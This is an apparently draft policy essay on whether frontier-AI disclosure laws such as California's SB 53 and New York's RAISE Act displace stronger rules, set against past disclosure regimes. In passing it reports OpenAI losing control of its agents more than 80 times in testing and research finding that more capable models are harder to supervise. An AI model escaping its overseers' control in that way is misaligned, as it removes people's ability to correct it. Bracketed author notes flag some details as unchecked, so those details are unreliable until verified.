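AI disclosure has met similar resistance. A 2026 Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House called it "unfixable", and it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The evidence is stronger for the claim that legislators pass disclosure mandates to show they are acting. Several of these laws followed a scandal or a disaster, when voters expected Congress to do something. Fung and colleagues note that some people support disclosure because it can prevent more intrusive rules.

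Public attention then fades, but the companies stay involved. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that laws with concentrated costs and widely spread benefits are hard to pass and easy to weaken. Suppose a rule costs five companies $10 million each and is worth $1 to each of 100 million people. The public gains twice what the companies lose, but only the companies have enough at stake individually to hire lobbyists.

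Lobbying has often shaped what companies must disclose. Congress exempted restaurants from the nutrition labels it required in 1990 and made labels voluntary for fresh meat, a major source of the fats the labels were meant to help people avoid. Manufacturers won the right to estimate their toxic releases.

### After the crash and after Bhopal

In 1933 Congress chose disclosure over a stronger rule. The first draft of the Securities Act would have let a federal agency stop a company from selling securities if the agency judged the business unsound. Congress dropped that power and required a prospectus instead. Felix Frankfurter, who advised President Roosevelt on the bill, called the Act a "modest first installment".

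Within three weeks of passing the disclosure law, Congress separated commercial from investment banking, and in 1935 it gave the SEC power to break up electricity holding companies. The earlier law clearly did not stop Congress from regulating finance. But Congress never gave federal officials the power to judge whether an offering was sound, which it had considered and dropped. Many states did judge offerings this way, and in 1996 Congress barred them from doing so for nationally listed securities. So disclosure did eventually replace a stronger rule, but that took an explicit federal ban.

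The Toxics Release Inventory fits the critics' account less well. Congress attached it to a law on planning for chemical emergencies, and the inventory got little attention at first. Even EPA considered it burdensome paperwork. Lawmakers were not using it to avoid a vote on pollution limits, and four years later they told EPA to set limits for 189 toxic air pollutants.

### What California dropped

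California's SB 1047 would have gone well beyond disclosure. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), it would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down, take reasonable safeguards before release, and have outside auditors check their compliance. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, created a state board to oversee developers, and required companies that rent out computing power to know who their customers were.

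Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but said the bill was not based on enough evidence about where the technology was heading. He then commissioned an expert report, which emphasized transparency.

SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but it sets no standard that a model must meet. It dropped the release ban, the shutdown requirement, the board and the duties on computing companies. In July 2025, legislators added a requirement for yearly outside audits starting in 2030, but they later removed it. Instead, developers only have to say whether they use outside evaluators, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

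Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* argues that California settled for disclosure for political reasons, because the companies are rich and influential and disclosure does not threaten their business. That is plausible, but the article infers it mostly from who the companies are. Legislators may instead have chosen disclosure because they didn't know which test a safe model should pass but could still require companies to describe their tests. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a company that opposes a standard will naturally say that there isn't enough evidence to set one.

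Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a year before SB 53 became law, so SB 53's passage cannot have caused the veto. He may have found the veto easier because he expected a milder bill to follow, but nobody has shown this. The more worrying possibility is that SB 53 makes legislators less willing to try again to pass a stronger bill.

### New York, Illinois and Colorado

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The act also no longer includes the outside evaluations and whistleblower protections from its first version.

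Illinois, by contrast, went beyond disclosure in 2026. Its SB 315 resembles California's law but also requires annual outside audits from 2028. The table is based on CSIS's comparison.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outside audit or evaluation | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Duties on computing companies | Yes | No | No | No |
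| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |

Illinois went further than California, which is some evidence that a disclosure law in one state doesn't satisfy lawmakers everywhere. The evidence is weak because Illinois had no frontier AI law of its own to make its legislators complacent. It would be stronger evidence if California or New York added audits to their existing laws.

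Colorado is the clearest case of a notice law replacing a stronger one. The state passed a broad law on high-risk AI systems in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 with one based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the old law. If Colorado would otherwise have repealed it or lost in court, the milder law preserved some regulation.

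### Congress and the states

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December 2026. After Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model in April, the White House briefly considered requiring developers to submit their most capable models for government review before release. The order it issued in June made the review voluntary.

Congress has been considering bills that could stop states from going further than a federal disclosure law, even if that law proved too weak. A House draft of June 2026 would have frozen state AI laws for three years, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against it. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, proposes audits and transparency reports for developers. It would also bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according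 to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Companies have a reasonable argument for one national rule. Food processors came to support federal nutrition labels because they faced conflicting state ones, and a small developer can't easily follow fifty sets of definitions. But Congress can set a national minimum and let more protective state laws stand, as the outline Trahan published in November would do. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her new version would also add audits and disclosure where AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

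### Does a mild option weaken support for a strong one?

In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested whether offering a weaker policy reduces support for a stronger one. They asked some people whether they would introduce a carbon tax. They gave others the additional option of a nudge that would sign households up for green electricity unless they opted out. People given this option were less likely to support the tax, even though they could have chosen both policies. The effect appeared across six experiments, including one with people involved in policymaking.

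The researchers think the nudge reduced support for the tax by giving people false hope that the problem could be solved without much cost. When they told participants how little the nudge would achieve, it no longer reduced support.

These experiments show that displacement can happen, but it may be weaker with AI rules. A carbon tax would raise the participants' own bills, so they had a personal reason to prefer a painless alternative. Most voters would not pay directly for a safety standard on a few AI companies. Legislators might be more tempted to settle for a weaker measure, because those companies can lobby them. The experiments also tested an automatic green tariff, not a disclosure law, and measured opinions on the spot. They couldn't show what happens after five years of published reports, when supporters expect disclosure to produce results.

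But the last result implies that a sponsor who presents a disclosure bill as the solution to catastrophic risk is more likely to weaken support for other measures than one who says it will produce information and perhaps modest improvements.

### Laws that grew and laws that withered

Mortgage disclosure is the best example of a first step toward stronger rules. The 1975 law only made banks report how much they lent in each neighborhood. Campaigners used the figures to show where banks were not lending, and two years later Congress required banks to serve the communities where they operated. In 1989 Congress also made them report borrowers' race, sex and income. That year the Federal Reserve refused a Chicago bank's merger because of its lending record. Banks pledged $8.8 billion in community agreements from 1977 to 1991, and more than $1 trillion from 1992 to 2000. The published data gave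 campaigners evidence to use in negotiations, though some of that lending would have happened anyway, and a wave of mergers gave campaigners many more chances to bargain.

Fung and colleagues judged in 2002 whether this and other American disclosure laws had improved since they began:

| What the law discloses | Wider use | Better accuracy | Wider scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
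| Mortgage lending | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Toxic releases | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nutrition in food | At first | No | For allergens only |
| Union finances | No | No | Barely |
| Plant closings | No | No | No |

They think disclosure laws expand when organized groups use the data and some of the organizations that must disclose benefit from better disclosure. Investors, analysts and stock exchanges all wanted better company accounts, but it still took about forty years to establish an authoritative body to set accounting standards. Union members had no comparable group to act for them, because the officers who had to disclose also ran the unions. In 1997, when the law covered 13 million union members, the Labor Department received 8,000 requests for the reports.

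These are the researchers' own judgments of cases they picked partly for variety, so we can't use the table to estimate what share of disclosure laws grow. A disclosure law can also grow without leading to a stronger rule. Company accounts have improved for decades without Congress returning to the idea of judging whether shares are worth buying. Laws can also shrink later, as the conflict minerals rule did when the SEC's staff stopped pressing companies to trace their supplies.

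Some of the AI companies that must disclose already support disclosure. Anthropic proposed a transparency framework to legislators in 2025, and the state laws require much of what the leading companies had already promised to do. If Fung and colleagues are right, this support should help the laws last. But the companies might accept the laws because complying requires so little change.

### Telling a substitute from a first step

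When a stronger law follows a disclosure law, a new disaster might be the cause. By November 2026 lawmakers were proposing compulsory kill switches again, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's outlook. Disclosure laws may have had little to do with this, since it came after an election in which 56 percent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice.

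Better evidence would come from comparing states where a disclosure bill narrowly passed with states where one narrowly failed, and counting the stronger laws each group passed afterwards. Records of the debates over those stronger laws would also help. Votes against audits because the state already has a transparency law would suggest that disclosure displaced stronger rules, while votes for audits because published reports turned out to be vague or false would suggest that it was a first step toward them. The state AI laws are too new for either test.

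Displacement also doesn't have to be large to matter. Suppose a strong rule would prevent ten serious accidents a year and a disclosure law one, and that a strong rule has a 30 percent chance of passing if there is no disclosure law. The expected benefit of holding out is three accidents prevented a year. If passing the disclosure law changes the chance of a strong rule to *q*, and the strong rule would make disclosure redundant, the two choices are equal when

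10*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) = 3, so *q* = 2/9 ≈ 22 percent.

If the disclosure law lowered the strong rule's chance of adoption by more than 8 percentage points, it would do more harm than good. But if the strong rule had only a 5 percent chance to begin with, the disclosure law would be worth having even if it reduced that chance to zero, because preventing one accident is better than preventing half an accident on average.

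After the veto of SB 1047, a strong law in California probably looked unlikely to pass, so accepting SB 53 was reasonable. A federal law that stops states from going further is harder to justify on these grounds, because it would reduce the chance of a stronger rule in every state.

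## Which conditions separate the disclosure rules that worked from those that failed?

Accepting a disclosure law in place of a stronger rule makes sense only if disclosure achieves something. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think it hardly ever does. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

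### The case against disclosure

Their favorite targets are fine print and the terms that everyone clicks through. A loan form helps a borrower only if she reads it, understands it and can use it. Suppose 20 percent of borrowers read the form, half of those understand it, and half of those can find a better loan. The form then helps

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5 percent

of borrowers. If lawmakers respond by adding pages, and the share who read it drops to 10 percent, it helps only 2.5 percent. Ben-Shahar compares disclosure to President Kennedy, who joked after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion that the worse he did, the more popular he got.

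In *The Failure of Mandated Discourse* (2011), Ben-Shahar and Schneider blame the failure of disclosure mandates on the politics behind them, the incentives of the companies that carry them out, and above all people's limited ability to use the information they receive. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), they conclude that lawmakers should decide which problems need regulation and then look for something that would help.

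In *The Efficacy of Information Policy*, the economist Clifford Winston (2008) reviewed *Full Disclosure*, the book by Fung and colleagues. He found no persuasive evidence that any of the policies in the book had worked, including those they considered successful. He called government information policies "weak solutions in search of a problem".

Mortgage disclosure was one of his examples. The published figures left out applicants' credit histories and debts, so readers could not tell whether a bank had rejected someone because of race. The gap in home ownership between white and minority families narrowed by only 2 percentage points from 1989 to 1998, and other researchers attributed the change to lower interest rates and a better economy. Home ownership responds slowly to changes in lending, though, because most families who own a home in a given year bought it earlier.

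Winston also pointed out that disclosure rules can reduce the information investors get. In 2000 the SEC stopped companies from giving important news to chosen analysts before everyone else. Small companies then lost 17 percent of the analysts who followed them and had to pay more to raise capital, according to a study that Fung and colleagues summarize.

He was right to doubt restaurant grades, although he credited the fall in illness to an *E. coli* scare and safer meat, not to the end of a salmonella outbreak. His case against financial disclosure is weaker because it relies heavily on investors' average returns, which are a poor test of such laws. Much of the best evidence on mines, greenhouse gases and fracking appeared after his review.

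### Why a few readers can be enough

[Note: the accounts of Craswell's and Bubb's replies come from memory and need checking at the source.]

The legal scholar Richard Craswell replied to Ben-Shahar and Schneider by distinguishing two purposes of disclosure, which are to help buyers choose among existing products and to give sellers a reason to improve them. A form that most people misunderstand does badly at helping them choose, but it can still lead to better products because a company may change a product for everyone to keep a few careful customers. In *TMI?*, a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book, Bubb argued that the failure of many existing forms doesn't show that better-designed ones would fail.

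These replies are convincing for most of the rules on disclosing company performance. Almost no one reads a water utility's violation record the way a borrower is supposed to read a loan form, yet recorded violations still fell. But the criticism also applies beyond consumer forms, because publishing company data can fail to put pressure on companies.

In *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains*, Maciá (2023) studied three years of conflict minerals filings. The market didn't punish companies whose filings implied a higher risk of funding the conflict. They had higher revenues and better share performance than companies whose filings implied a lower risk, and their number grew. Maciá suggests that readers may have taken an unflattering filing as a sign of honesty or of a focus on profit. Successful companies may also have had more complicated supply chains, so the filings need not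 have caused the difference.

A smaller group of companies did face some market pressure. A non-profit had scored them on how carefully they checked their suppliers, and those with good scores had higher revenues in later quarters. Here too, good management might explain both the scores and the revenue. But the result fits the evidence from fracking and college rankings, where people responded once someone made the data easy to use.

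### Making disclosure part of everyday decisions

Fung and colleagues argue that a disclosure rule's success depends on whether the information becomes *embedded*, meaning that people use it as a normal part of making decisions. Most people settle for a choice that is good enough, so they ignore facts that take much effort to find. Information becomes embedded among users if it helps them get something they want, reaches them when and where they make the decision, and makes sense to them, as a hygiene grade on a restaurant door does.

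The company's managers must also consider users' reactions when making decisions, so they have to notice, understand and care about those reactions. Some managers act on reactions they only expect, as food companies did when they introduced healthier products well before nutrition labels became compulsory, according to Fung and colleagues.

In *Full Disclosure*, they rated eight American policies, which they chose partly because researchers had already evaluated them:

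- They rated company accounts, Los Angeles restaurant grades and mortgage disclosure highly effective.
- They rated nutrition labels, toxic-release reports and data sheets on workplace chemicals moderately effective.
- They rated surgical report cards and advance notice of plant closings ineffective, though they thought New York's report cards might be moderately effective.

The ratings summarize other people's studies, and the evidence behind them varies a lot. For workplace chemicals, one study found only 51 percent of data sheets were at least partly accurate in every section. Another found 30 percent of employers had switched to safer chemicals, mostly because companies that bought chemicals, rather than workers, used the sheets. For heart surgery, 87 percent of Pennsylvania's cardiologists said the report cards had little or no influence on where they sent patients. Workers received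 plant-closing notices 60 days ahead, usually long after managers had decided to close the plant.

Later work overturned the rating for restaurants, which depended on a supposed fall in hospital admissions. The rating for surgeons' report cards may also be too simple, because surgeons seem to have responded to them even though few patients did.

These corrections show that embeddedness helps predict whether people will react to a figure, but not whether their reaction will reduce the harm. Restaurant grades were firmly embedded among both customers and restaurants, yet had no clear health benefit. Recorded water violations fell even though the water reports were barely embedded among customers. Fung and colleagues call embeddedness necessary but not sufficient, and the water results cast doubt on whether it is even necessary.

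### When to use something else

Weil and colleagues list several situations in which governments should look for an alternative to disclosure. One is when experts don't agree on how to measure the problem. Hospital errors are an example, because it can take a long investigation to tell an error from an unavoidable bad outcome.

Disclosure rules also fail when nobody can explain the risk clearly. After 2001 the United States used five colors to announce the threat of terrorism. People could tell that red was worse than blue, but not what might happen or where, and the advice at blue was to "be alert to suspicious activity".

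Disclosure also needs an agency that can design and supervise it. Some legal scholars doubted that the SEC, which protects investors, had the expertise to oversee a rule about armed groups in Congo. A ban is better when any exposure is unacceptable, as with mercury in food. If the government already knows which safety practice it wants, it can require that practice instead of disclosure.

Sometimes a price would work better than disclosure. Winston points out that airlines must publish how often their flights are late, but charging them more to use busy airports at peak times would reduce delays much more.

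### Seven conditions to check

The theory and the cases together suggest seven conditions, each of which someone could test:

1. The law requires a comparable figure that tracks the harm. If it does, companies with worse figures should go on to cause more harm.
2. Someone independent checks the figure. Comparing it with audits, hospital records or pollution monitors shows how much companies leave out.
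3. Some readers can act on it, by buying elsewhere, selling shares, opposing a permit or tightening a rule.
4. The company loses something it values when they act, such as revenue, a merger or its managers' reputation.
5. The company can reduce the harm at low cost.
6. The harm can't easily move to exempt plants, unlisted chemicals or patients whom doctors turn away. Testing this requires data on places and people the rule doesn't cover.
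7. Someone revises the rule as companies and technology change. For example, Weil and colleagues warn that disclosures about financial risk become obsolete when banks invent new products.

Most of these conditions matter because they affect a comparison of three costs. Let *B* be what a bad figure costs the company, *c* the cost of really reducing the harm, and *g* the cost of the cheapest way to improve the figure without reducing the harm. A company that cares only about money will reduce the harm if

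*c* < *B* and *c* < *g*.

Readers who can act raise *B*. A good measure, independent checks and wide coverage raise *g*.

Suppose a bad figure costs a factory $500,000 a year (*B*), and cleaner equipment that would improve the figure costs $300,000. If the factory can get the same improvement by changing its estimating method for $20,000 (*g*), it will change the method. But if an auditor has a 50 percent chance of catching the change and the fine is $1 million, changing the method has an expected cost of $520,000, and the equipment is cheaper. Without the auditor, getting more people to read the figure would not have helped, because it would have raised *B* and left *g* at $20,000.

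### How the cases compare

The table applies the seven conditions to the main cases. The entries are rough judgments, and a question mark means there is too little evidence to judge.

| Rule | Figure tracks harm | Independent check | Readers can act | Company loses | Cheap to improve | Harm can't move | Revised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts, 1964 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Partly | Yes | Share prices rose about 3.5% |
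| Mine safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | ? | Serious injuries fell about 13% |
| Greenhouse gases | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | ? | Emissions fell about 8% |
| Drinking water | Yes | Partly | No | ? | ? | Yes | ? | Recorded health violations fell about 33% |
| Trans-fat labels | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | Levels in blood fell 58%, partly for other reasons |
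| Fracking chemicals | No | ? | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Salt in rivers fell 9–14% |
| Toxic releases | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Probably a small real cut |
| Restaurant grades | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Sales shifted, but no clear fall in illness |
| Calorie counts | Yes | ? | Yes | Partly | No | ? | ? | People chose about 2% fewer calories |
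| Surgeons' death rates | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Surgery improved, but sicker patients probably suffered |
| Medical devices | No | No | Partly | Partly | ? | ? | Partly | Many late or missing reports, and effect on safety unknown |
| Conflict minerals | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | Miners lost income, and violence didn't fall |
| Concrete prices | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | ? | No | Prices rose 15–20% |

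Six of the thirteen rules were followed by a fairly clear improvement: those on company accounts, mine safety, greenhouse gases, drinking water, trans fat and fracking. This included five of the seven rules whose disclosed figure tracked the harm well, and one of the other six. None of the three rules under which the harm could easily move elsewhere was followed by a clear improvement.

Whether readers could act on the information made less difference than most supporters of disclosure would expect. Improvements followed three of the five rules whose readers could act, and three of the other eight. One reason is that managers sometimes respond to the figures before any outsider does.

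Fracking disclosure doesn't fit these conditions well, because water quality improved even though the disclosure forms didn't measure it. A good list of conditions should have allowed for the effect of publicity itself.

The rule requiring disclosure of concrete prices is harder to explain with these conditions, because it met four of the seven and still left buyers worse off. We would have to add an eighth condition, that competitors can't use the disclosed figures against customers.

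### The danger of explaining the same cases twice

Adding that condition would make the list fit the thirteen cases better, but it wouldn't show that the list can predict outcomes. The seven conditions came partly from these cases, so it is not surprising that the list explains them fairly well.

Suppose a condition has nothing to do with success, and we fill in its column by tossing a coin. The chance that it matches the result in at least ten of thirteen cases is

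(286 + 78 + 13 + 1) ÷ 2¹³ ≈ 4.6 percent.

Someone who tries twenty such conditions has about a 61 percent chance of finding at least one that fits this well. The entries in the table are also less independent than coin tosses. We call fracking precautions cheap partly because operators seem to have taken them, and a rule's flaws are easier to see once we know it failed. Fung and colleagues had the same problem, since they judged both how embedded each policy was and how well it worked.

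A fairer test would have people score a new set of rules without knowing the results, then check whether the scores predict which rules worked. Until someone does that, the conditions are more useful for finding weak points in a proposed law than for predicting the size of its effect. The most trustworthy conditions have direct evidence from inside a case. For example, the warnings about shifting harm and unchecked figures don't depend on the table, because researchers caught surgeons and nursing homes doing these things.

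## Does frontier AI meet these conditions?

Frontier AI has few leading developers, and the people who follow them closely are unusually expert. Disclosure therefore starts from a better position than it did with restaurants or minerals. But no law yet requires a measure of how dangerous a model is that can be compared across models, outside checks are mostly voluntary, and some of the most important reports go to officials in confidence.

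[Note: the details of the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, the compute estimate for Grok 4, the scores in both ratings, the two earlier AI mandates, OpenAI's reading of its own framework, and SB 53's rules on employees, yearly reports and updates come from memory and need checking at the source. The Medicare and Gemini incidents of 2026 are missing and still need to be researched.]

### What developers must publish

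The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main requirements apply to developers that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide that a model has become dangerous and what they do about it. With each new model, they must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. Other covered developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses.

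SB 53 also requires reports that the public doesn't see. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, and large developers must regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law exempts both kinds of report from public records requests, according to the text on CounselStack, so they are confidential reporting to a regulator rather than mandated disclosure. The law's public requirements aren't targeted transparency either, because each company writes its framework in its own terms.

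New York's RAISE Act will require much the same from January 2027. The EU's rules cover more models, but more of the information they require goes only to the EU's AI Office.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Much the same | Over 10²⁵ operations, or models the Commission designates |
| Public | Safety framework and risk summaries | Much the same | Summary of training data, and safety summaries where needed |
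| Confidential | Incidents and risks from internal use | Incidents | Full framework, model reports and incidents |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Some early commentary on SB 53 claimed that no model had reached its computing threshold. That is out of date. The research group Epoch AI put xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and keeps them 35 percent busy. It will use

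100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations.

Several companies have clusters larger than that, but few publish how much computing they use, so outsiders often can't be sure whether a particular model is covered.

### No agreed measure of danger

The first condition is a comparable figure that tracks the harm, and frontier AI doesn't have one. SB 53 lets each developer define its own danger thresholds and choose its own tests. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain cyberattack in 30 percent of attempts. A company that gives it one attempt will report a success rate of 30 percent. A company that gives it ten attempts and counts any success will report

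1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97 percent.

Both figures are honest, and a reader who compared them would think the second model was far more dangerous.

Counting disasters won't work either, because SB 53 is mainly about events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Suppose one company has a 1 percent chance of causing such a disaster each year and another has a 5 percent chance. The first has a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without one, and the second has a 60 percent chance. We could therefore learn very little about which company was safer from a decade without a disaster.

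Near misses are more common and might make a better measure. California's attorney general says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But a company that looks harder will find more near misses, as with faulty medical devices. The count also has to be compared with the number of test runs, since 80 losses of control in a million runs is a lower rate than 20 in 100,000.

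The legislature's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", which SB 53 does not provide. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of mismatch a specification gap, though it covers a different group of rules, which require developers to describe their training data. Under California's version of those rules, an author can learn that a dataset includes copyrighted work but not whether it includes her book.

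### Who checks what companies publish

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable. The law doesn't require anyone to look for false or misleading statements. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, as long as they explain why and keep the unredacted version for five years.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts at Governor Newsom's request, went further than this. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with outside evaluations and legal protection for the evaluators. California mostly chose to trust companies and adopted little of the recommended verification.

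Outsiders can check some claims. Anyone with access to a released model can repeat a published test on it, whereas nobody can remeasure a factory's emissions from last year. But outsiders can't test a model that never leaves the company, or see what a released model would do without its safeguards. Other claims can't be verified by testing the model. Shen and colleagues point out that questioning a model won't reveal whether people agreed to the use of their data.

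Government testing comes closer to meeting these conditions. According to CSIS, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The agreements are voluntary, so a company that expects an embarrassing result can decline to renew its agreement.

Employees may be the best check, as they were for corporate fraud. SB 53 forbids companies to punish certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer whose job is different may have no protection under SB 53 for reporting a problem. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible.

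### Readers with power over the companies

Frontier AI does much better on the third condition, that some readers can act on what is disclosed. Academic researchers and independent evaluators read the safety documents of a few companies line by line. Corporate customers can ask about a published weakness before signing a contract, and insurers can ask before writing a policy. The companies also compete for a small number of skilled researchers, some of whom care a great deal about safety and could work for a competitor.

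Ordinary users have less power because switching may not make anyone safer. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that after the state sued in November 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson said it was singling the company out for a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. That is partly a defense, but if it is true, a worried customer has no much safer company to switch to. The people at risk also may not be customers.

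Courts could be the most important readers of companies' disclosures. Lily Li, a lawyer quoted by the privacy association IAPP, expects consumers to use them as evidence of deceptive practices. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes another way that published safety practices could matter in court. In 1932 an American court held a tugboat's owners responsible for lost cargo because the tug had no working radio receiver. Most tugs didn't have one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo. If one AI company publishes a cheap and effective safeguard, a plaintiff could similarly argue that its competitors should have used it.

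Legal risk can also make disclosures worse. A company that promises constant monitoring and fails to provide it is easier to sue than one that promises "appropriate" monitoring. Lawyers will therefore want vague frameworks, and SB 53 sets no standard format that would prevent this.

The fourth condition is that the company loses something when readers act. Fines alone won't meet this condition, because the maximum of $1 million is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover, and a much smaller share for the leaders. If proper monitoring costs $50 million a year, a company that cares only about fines will do without it even if it is certain to get caught. The larger losses are a damaged reputation, difficulty recruiting and legal expenses. These companies plausibly worry about all three, but we know of no study that has measured whether a bad disclosure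 drives away customers or job applicants.

### What the ratings show

There are so few frontier AI companies that an information intermediary can cover the whole industry on a small budget, and two already do so regularly. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, uses a panel of experts to grade companies in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. The table shows the December 2025 results for the companies that appeared in both. The safety scores are grade-point averages, where an A is worth 4.

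| Company | Transparency, out of 100 | Safety grade | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ | 2.67 |
| Google (DeepMind for safety) | 41 | C | 2.08 |
| OpenAI | 35 | C+ | 2.31 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | D | 1.02 |
| Meta | 31 | D | 1.10 |
| Alibaba | 26 | D− | 0.98 |
| xAI | 14 | D | 1.17 |

The transparency and safety rankings roughly agree, partly because companies earn credit on the safety index for sharing information. Neither ranking measures danger directly. IBM came first for transparency with 95 points, but it doesn't build the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the safety index, also campaigns for stricter AI rules, which makes it easier for a company to dismiss a bad grade.

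It's hard to see a lasting effect of these ratings on the companies. The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, when developers began sending the researchers information directly, then fell to 41 in 2025. Some of the fall is because the researchers made the questions harder and added companies such as xAI. But if ratings had steadily pushed companies toward openness, we would expect a better result. A more recent edition of the safety index, which covers nine companies, warned that many were quietly retreating from safety commitments, according to KQED.

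Published ratings did change conduct in the Chinese trial, but largely through inspectors, and AI companies have few of those.

### Cheap precautions and hidden models

The fifth condition, that the risk is fairly cheap to reduce, holds for some AI risks. A company can isolate its test computers better and watch its agents more closely. Other precautions are expensive, such as delaying a valuable model for six months while competitors catch up, and some problems have no known solution. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state's lawsuit cites OpenAI's own research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. We expect disclosure to encourage better isolation, much as it seems to have made frackers more careful with wastewater, but it is much less likely to produce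 a long delay.

Frontier AI does badly on the sixth condition, because risk can move to places the public can't see. SB 53 requires a company to publish a report when it makes a new model available for others to use. A company that keeps its most dangerous model for its own research doesn't have to publish anything about that model, only a general account of how it manages internal risks. Risk could also move to developers below the revenue or computing thresholds. The EU can designate a smaller model as dangerous, which closes part of this gap.

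Frontier AI looks more likely to meet the seventh condition, revision. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, and lawmakers are paying attention. The remaining danger is that competitors will use the disclosed details against each other or race harder. That danger depends mostly on whether companies publish capabilities or safety measures.

### The first year of SB 53

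Companies have published frameworks and risk summaries under SB 53, but most of the large developers were publishing similar documents before it passed. The legislature said so in the law and added that not every developer's reports were consistent or sufficient. The law may have stopped some companies from publishing less, but one year is too short to tell.

The first public accusation came within six weeks. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at cyberattacks. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act on its own for long periods, and that the framework's wording was unclear. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "confident in our compliance"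 (Nolan, 2026).

The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing state law, but we know of no charge that followed. Because OpenAI had published its framework, an outside group with no access to the company could compare what OpenAI had promised with what it had released. The dispute also shows the weakness of letting companies write their own rules, since they then get the first say on what those rules mean.

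The California Office of Emergency Services' first yearly incident report to the legislature is due on January 1, 2027, according to the office's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will combine the incidents and leave out names, so readers won't be able to tell which company had the most.

### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

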